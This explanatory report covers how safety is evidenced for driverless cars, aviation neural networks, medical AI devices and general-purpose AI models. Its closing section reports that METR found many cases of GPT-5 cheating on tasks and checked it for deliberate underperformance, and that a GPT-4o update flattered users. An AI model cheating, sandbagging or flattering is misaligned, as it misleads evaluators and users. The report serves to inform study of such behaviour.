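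Throwing away all the old evidence seems too strict when engineers have changed only a few lines of code. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to keep some of it. In the paper's example, a car has driven safely through a winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer will be no more dangerous. Under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter count as much as about 120 in summer.

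This example assumes that the software stays the same, and the three researchers leave updates for future work. An update could weaken the old evidence, because a new version can fail in ways the old one never did. The exchange rate also depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence, which is partly a judgement.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. US law requires driverless car companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo uses these reports to count its crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

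The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo takes their crash data from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
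|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 180. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's advantage was largest at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end collisions, at 88 instead of 169.

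Waymo's cars are also often empty, so there are fewer people to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars, most of them Waymo's, happened with no passenger inside. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. This finding concerns the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

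An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small.

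Human drivers are an undemanding standard because some are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot make a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than the newest human-driven cars.

#### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. That is almost exactly the distance the simplest test requires, but the test allows no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the study's method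 counts crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

The serious injuries are better evidence. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58, and most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. A car that rarely speeds and can't have a drunk driver should be involved in fewer of both. A new kind of fault, like the one that made the Cruise car drag a pedestrian, could make serious injuries a less reliable guide to deaths.

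The study also combines every version of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo explains that separate results for each version would cover too few miles to be statistically useful. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets, but weaker evidence that the next software release will be.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's good record did not cover freeways, where its cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives most of the sequence:

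1. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars did not always detect construction zones.
2. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Some had driven past signs closing the ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed freeway service.
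3. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco.
4. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.
5. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

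On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving places where a person directs traffic (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no fix for one of the two faults.

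The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban. It first wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The fault returned after the June recall, either because the first correction was incomplete or because it did not cover every kind of closure. Either way, Waymo had tested the correction and judged it good enough to resume service.

A system can have a serious fault and still have an excellent average safety record. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 50,000 miles, enters it one time in ten, and injures someone in one in 100 of those cases. That would add 0.02 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, and the total would still be 82% lower than the rate for human drivers. But a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would enter eight closed lanes a week and injure someone about every three months. The fault would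 not appear in the injury statistics until the first injury.

Faults in a fleet also differ from human mistakes because every car can have the same fault. The 3/p formula treats each mile as an independent trial, an assumption that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes. If three cars enter the same road closure on the same day, that is closer to one failure than to three. A fault that appears only in an unusual situation, such as a storm or a large evacuation, could affect hundreds of cars at once after years of good results. But one software update can correct the fault in all of them.

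It is hard to judge whether the ban made the roads safer. Some passengers will now travel with human drivers, who may be more dangerous on freeways than Waymo's cars. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison.

### Substitutes for miles

Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles by the time its public service opened in 2020, nearly all of them with a trained driver at the wheel. That was less than a tenth of what the simplest test for deaths requires, so Waymo relied on other evidence.

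#### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another driver swerves dangerously close in front of the car once every 100,000 miles. Engineers can simulate 10,000 such swerves at different speeds and distances. Recording that many on the road would take a billion miles of driving. If the car crashes in two of the simulations, these swerves should cause 2/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 crashes per billion miles. Engineers can quickly repeat the test after a software change.

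Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

These results depend on how well the simulation imitates sensors and people. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real driver did, engineers have to estimate how everyone else would have responded. The estimated crash total also omits any situation that isn't on the list to be simulated. If nobody lists a police officer holding back traffic on a freeway, the total includes no crashes from that situation, however badly the car would handle it.

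#### Staged expansion

Companies also limit the harm from unknown faults by expanding gradually. Waymo tests on closed courses first and then on public roads in phases, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after its first driverless service on city streets.

The 3/p formula shows why this helps. After 10 million miles without a serious injury, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per 10 million miles. At that limit, it should expect at most 0.3 serious injuries over the next million miles, but as many as 30 over the next 100 million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method that uses such limits to decide how far a fleet can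 expand at each stage.

The calculation assumes that future miles will resemble those already driven. A new city may have different buses, and a freeway has higher speeds and different closures. Each stage also exposes other road users to a risk they did not choose. Kalra and Paddock nevertheless recommended trial services with shared liability and rules that change as evidence accumulates, because they saw no way to remove the uncertainty beforehand.

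Waiting can also do harm, because wider use might improve the cars faster and save more lives overall, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out. But crashes by unready cars could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. One crash helped to end the service of one company, Cruise.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers arguing that a car will stay out of closed lanes might claim that it recognises cones and signs, that its map receives notices of planned roadworks, and that it stops and contacts a remote employee for help when the cones and signs it detects don't match the map. Each claim needs its own evidence from tests, simulation or analysis.

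Waymo checks each new software release against its own safety criteria, and uses its safety case to explain why those criteria are adequate. This approach makes better use of engineers' knowledge than counting miles does. If an update changes only how the car recognizes traffic cones, engineers can identify which claims in the safety case it affects and repeat the tests that support them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends assessing the impact of each change, planning new tests, and then updating the argument and approving it again. If engineers release an update gradually, they also have to check that cars running the old and new versions behave safely together.

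The argument can still omit a danger nobody thought of, and the company that writes it wants to launch the service. Its evidence may also be less informative than it looks. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that if the records give only the total number of failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can become dangerously overconfident.

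## Machine learning in aircraft and medical devices

Waymo could carry passengers in Arizona without first proving to a state regulator that its software was safe. Makers of airliners and many medical devices need approval before anyone uses their products. Regulators developed the approval rules when programmers wrote every instruction, and now have to decide what evidence to accept for software that learns from data. Aviation regulators have approved almost no software of this kind, while the FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

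### Tracing each instruction to a requirement

Airborne software generally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. The amount of work the standard requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 |
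| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of route | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Suppose an aircraft must warn the pilot when it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes an instruction with two conditions, and engineers record which requirement it implements. They also check that every instruction traces back to a requirement, because one that doesn't could cause an unintended function that ordinary tests miss. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

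A neural network consists of layers of nodes, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a single number. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples, so nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised doesn't show how thoroughly the network has been tested either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every node takes part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

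The networks that companies now propose for aircraft always give the same output for the same input, because engineers freeze the weights before installation. Bas Gouverneur, head of the Swiss company Daedalean, makes this point in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. These networks therefore satisfy the standard's assumption of repeatable output, although *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that networks violate it. The difficulty is instead that a network may meet a requirement on 99.9% of test images, and engineers cannot find the line of code that makes it fail on the rest.

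The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace much of the missing tracing with evidence about the data and the training, which it calls learning assurance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the developers of a camera system that spots other aircraft would have to:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will work, such as the weather, the light and the distance.
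2. Collect examples and show that they represent those conditions.
3. Train the network and test it on examples that it has not seen.
4. Estimate how well the results will carry over to new situations.
5. Move the frozen network to the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves in the same way.

The second step is hard because the data has to cover combinations of conditions. If six conditions each have five settings, there are 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would make about 1.6 million. With ten conditions, the total is almost a billion images. Developers therefore have to argue that some combinations don't matter or that the network will handle them even though they aren't in the data.

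### Changing anything changes everything

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the coupling inside learned systems as the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything") in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model combines all its inputs, so changing one input can alter the best weights for the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of examples can have the same effect.

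Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's distance from two sensors, and each sensor's typical error is as large as the typical variation in the distance itself. The best estimate gives a weight of 1/3 to each sensor and 1/3 to the average distance. If engineers then halve the first sensor's error, its best weight rises to 2/3 and the second sensor's falls to 1/6, even though the second sensor hasn't changed. Retraining a network can change thousands or millions of weights in this way, and a design structure matrix for them would have a mark in nearly every cell.

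Sculley and colleagues also warn about systems in which one model learns to correct another's errors. Improving the corrected model can then make the whole system worse, much as fixing a single coding error would have unbalanced the Max Planck climate model.

The coupling between a machine learning model's weights mainly adds testing, as it does for driverless cars. It causes little of the redesign that delays cars and aircraft, because a computer readjusts all the weights at once.

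Aircraft makers can limit the problem by putting the network inside a module. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby told a panel that his company uses machine learning for only three functions of its automated flight system (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Conventional software and hardware around the network detect faults and switch to a safe mode. This works well when a simple program can recognise a bad answer, such as a recommended altitude above the aircraft's limit. It is less useful when a camera system misses a glider, because a simple program cannot detect the glider either.

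### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells medical records software, developed a program that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often judge such programs by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

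In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the program produced these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or two thirds, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It performed poorly outside Michigan too. The systematic review combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across individual sites from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

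One reason for the gap was that the program's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this as using information from the future. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so this input made the program look accurate on old records. The input is of little use in a hospital, because the doctor has already acted by the time the prescription raises the score.

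A second group at Michigan, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, tested this explanation in 2024. The program's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to respond. The program therefore seems to have learned partly from the doctors' suspicions.

Epic's program was a logistic regression, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. This is one of the simplest kinds of learned model, little more than a weighted sum. The essay blames complex models with too many unconstrained inputs, but a simple model can also learn the wrong thing if its developers choose the wrong inputs. Testing it on records from the same source as its training data will not reveal the mistake.

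Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but most alerts were still false. This is hard to avoid when few patients have sepsis. If one patient in 20 has it, and a program catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 15% of other patients, only 22% of its alerts will be correct.

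The FDA had not reviewed the first version, so hospitals got the program quickly. The program was already in wide use by the time of the large independent test.

### Proving that a network is safe

No amount of testing can cover every possible input to a neural network, but for some small networks, researchers can prove that a certain kind of failure cannot happen.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input, x, and two nodes, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). The output is their sum. To prove that the output is never below 1, consider whether each node is on (above zero) or off:

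- If both are on, the output is x + 1 − x = 1.
- If only the first is on, x is at least 1, and so is the output.
- If only the second is on, x is zero or less, and the output, 1 − x, is at least 1.
- Both cannot be off, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

These four cases cover every value of x, including those nobody would have thought to test. But the number of cases doubles with each node, so a network with 300 nodes has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

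#### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes the position, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each had 300 nodes and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and together they needed less than three megabytes.

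Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method that could rule out such errors. It starts with the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, and looks for an input that would break the rule. At first it ignores whether nodes are on or off, then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. It considers a node's on and off cases separately only when these corrections keep failing. After it had done this for about 10% of the nodes, the others often had only one possible state left.

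The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear" when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Keep the score for "clear" within a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Never rank "clear" as the worst advice in similar situations | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
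| Never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are at very different heights | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| At very different heights, follow "weak left" only with "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network, but then someone would have to prove every rule for that network again.

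The 35 failures in the third row turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the engineers decided that this was acceptable even when the intruder was far away. The rule was wrong here, which shows why verification does not replace validation. A proof about the network also does not cover faulty sensors, like the ones that gave false readings to the 737 MAX's software.

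#### How far proofs reach in 2026

The methods have become much faster. By 2022 the best programs in an annual competition could answer nearly all of 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within about two minutes each. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Katz method to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

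However, proofs about large neural networks usually cover only very small changes to particular images. A proof might show that slightly brightening one photograph of a runway will not change the network's output, which is far weaker than proving that the network recognises every runway.

The main obstacle is writing the rule. ACAS Xu's inputs include distance and speed, so "the intruder is directly ahead" is easy to express in numbers. A camera's inputs are millions of pixels, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixels show a glider. Faster computers will not solve that problem. A review cited by *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no single method is enough at every level of risk, and that formal verification meets only some certification objectives.

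### Writing aviation's rules

EASA has tried to write general guidance before approving products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and write general rules later. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, is preparing a technical standard that both agencies could accept. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

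| Organisation | Started | Published so far | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | First roadmap, February 2020 | Guidance in 2021 and 2024, first proposed rules in November 2025 | Final rules and a second proposal |
| FAA | Advisers' recommendation, 2022 | Roadmap, 2024 | General guidance, after more individual cases |
| SAE and EUROCAE | Joint committee, 2019 | Statement of concerns, April 2021 | ARP6983/ED-324, due on 31 December 2026 |

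EASA's second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it would come in 2026. In September 2026 it had not appeared, and EASA still had to respond to comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Meanwhile, EASA has kept widening its guidance, and in June it published a draft that covers systems with no person present during the operation (EASA, 2026).

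The FAA started later. It hired a chief scientist for AI in June 2022 and began writing its roadmap in May 2023 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The roadmap sets out principles but no detailed certification rules.

The joint standard has slipped at least twice. In mid-2025 EUROCAE still listed a target of 31 December 2025. By August the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments and aimed for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The current target is the end of 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting documents, including worked examples, for June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, it will have taken about seven years.

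The first edition will also leave out the most dangerous uses. It covers only networks that engineers train before installation, on examples with known answers, and only up to level C. EASA takes the same position for now. One reason may be that higher levels require much more evidence. A major failure is permitted up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so by the 3/p formula engineers need 300,000 hours without one, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure. Research on the higher levels continues, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through a level A example.

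The agencies also disagree about what to check. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers train a network and too little on the finished product. If the agencies do not settle this, a company may have to certify the same system twice.

### Which learned functions have approval

Collins Aerospace chose an easy first case, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function already existed in conventional software, and a bad recommendation would have only a minor effect, so the function falls under level D. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year to agree on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules. The FAA approved this method of showing compliance, which is a step short of approving a product for use.

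PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US company Avidyne, is more ambitious. It uses three cameras to spot birds, gliders and other aircraft and warns the pilot. It falls under level C. Avidyne applied for FAA certification in December 2021, according to AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead AI Avionics* (2022). AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that by June 2025 Daedalean had passed two of the four audits and expected approval at the end of that year.

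AOPA wrote in autumn 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of the AI avionics firm Daedalean in January 2026 (Aerospace Testing International, *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean*, 2026). A later overview, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, still describes safety-critical uses as a future step.

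The lack of an agreed method has probably delayed PilotEye more than its interactions with the rest of the aircraft have, because it only advises the pilot and works alongside other traffic warnings. Gouverneur says his company's application was the first practical test of the regulators' new concepts, and that the FAA and EASA have followed each other's progress throughout. As with Boeing's phased authorisation, later applicants should need less time if the regulators reuse what they have learned.

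### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets special duties for "high-risk" AI, including managing risks, checking data quality, keeping records and allowing human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, which under the Act included medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

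Late technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not say how to measure it. Standards are supposed to supply such details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish this work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it wanted the start of the duties to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates instead.

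The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on which systems count as high-risk, because officials wanted more time to deal with feedback, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

The rules for aircraft are made separately. The AI Act leaves EASA to bring the Act's requirements into aviation law, which EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* names as the first aim of its rulemaking. If a standard is late, an aircraft maker without an accepted way to show that its network is safe cannot sell it. But under the AI Act, companies can keep selling many high-risk systems while they wait, with fewer checks than lawmakers intended.

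### The FDA's faster route

By July 2025 the FDA's public list of authorised devices that use AI had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. One typical product checks brain scans for bleeding and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's queue.

Almost all of these devices used a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. This usually takes months and often does not require a new clinical trial. For the brain-scan program, the maker can collect old scans, have specialists mark the bleeds and measure how many the program finds. It does not have to wait for patients to get better or worse, as a drug company does.

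The comparison with aviation is not entirely fair, because a radiologist normally also looks at every scan, and an error usually affects only one patient. The FDA also asks how a product compares with an existing one, while an aircraft maker may have to show that a failure is extremely rare in absolute terms.

#### Agreeing future changes in advance

Makers of learned software often want to retrain it when they have more data or when hospitals buy new scanners. A significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI products two years later. A plan has three parts:

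1. A description of the changes that the maker expects to make.
2. A protocol for each change, which says what data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the program, what results are good enough, and how it will inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect each other.

The maker of the brain-scan program might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol could require a test on 500 new scans with bleeds, in which the updated program must find at least as many bleeds as the old one, within a set margin. If it passes, the maker can release it without another application; otherwise, the maker has to keep the old version. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, needs a new application.

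These plans take account of the CACE principle. Because retraining may change the program's behaviour everywhere, the maker tests the whole program again, but it no longer has to wait for a new review each time. Durand would like aviation to have a similar arrangement for updating networks, but regulators and companies have not yet defined one.

The plan relies on tests that can miss rare faults. If the program finds 95% of bleeds, a test on 500 bleeds gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. The test would reveal a large drop in accuracy but could easily miss a new fault that affects one bleed in 1,000.

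#### Thin evidence

Critics argue that the FDA accepts too little evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (John Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not give the study design, more than 95% did not describe the patients' demographics, and only six reported data from a randomised trial. A 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine* found no published clinical validation for 43% of the 521 devices it covered.

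The FDA may have seen details that a public summary leaves out, and a program that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a randomised trial. But Epic's predictor also did well on its maker's data before it failed elsewhere, so it matters whether a test includes patients from other hospitals. A hospital cannot tell whether the results apply to its own patients without knowing who was in the test.

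Recalls provide some evidence of harm from weak testing. Of 950 AI devices in one study, 60 had been recalled, some more than once, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record. Many recalls concern faults that a software update can fix, so the number of recalls does not measure how many patients were hurt. The recalls do suggest that longer testing could have caught some faults before release.

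## General-purpose AI models and the time their safety testing takes

A program that finds bleeding in brain scans has one intended use, so its maker knows what to test. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer for hours. Some of these uses are safety-critical, and the developer cannot list every possible use in advance. New versions still appear every few months or even weeks.

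Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which can take months on tens of thousands of chips. In the second, developers reward the network for good answers and completed tasks. They can make many new versions by repeating only the second stage on the same pretrained network.

### Release dates and testing times

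These are some of the main releases in the GPT family from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026, at first to a limited group of customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
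| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |

The gaps between releases are shorter than the development times because OpenAI works on several models at once. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came out 13 months after GPT-5.

OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 some testers had only days to evaluate a new model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

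METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Testing took longer than four weeks in total, since developers also test earlier versions during training.

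### Why the cycles are short

Waymo needs more cars to run more road tests at once, but an AI developer can run 10,000 copies of a model and pay only for the computing. Engineers can change how a model is trained, run thousands of automated tests overnight and compare the results in the morning.

Developers can also correct a model after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Boeing, by contrast, has to rework each early 777X separately. Developers can make such quick corrections only while the model stays on their own computers, because they cannot recall copies that the public has downloaded.

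Most countries do not require approval before an AI model is released. The EU requires developers to assess the risks of the most powerful models, but it does not certify them. The US government has intervened in individual cases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. An executive order that month called for developers to give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls it licensing in practice.

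### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

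The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

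Completing half of the tasks is also a low standard for safety-critical work. METR estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes for 50% success, but only 55 minutes for 80%. If the same S-shaped curve continued, the horizon for 99% success would be about 35 seconds. The curve may not hold that far, but a long time horizon at 50% success doesn't mean that a model is reliable.

#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

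METR also studied how fast research is moving at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was an index combining many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

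The exact figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

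AI capabilities can accelerate for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

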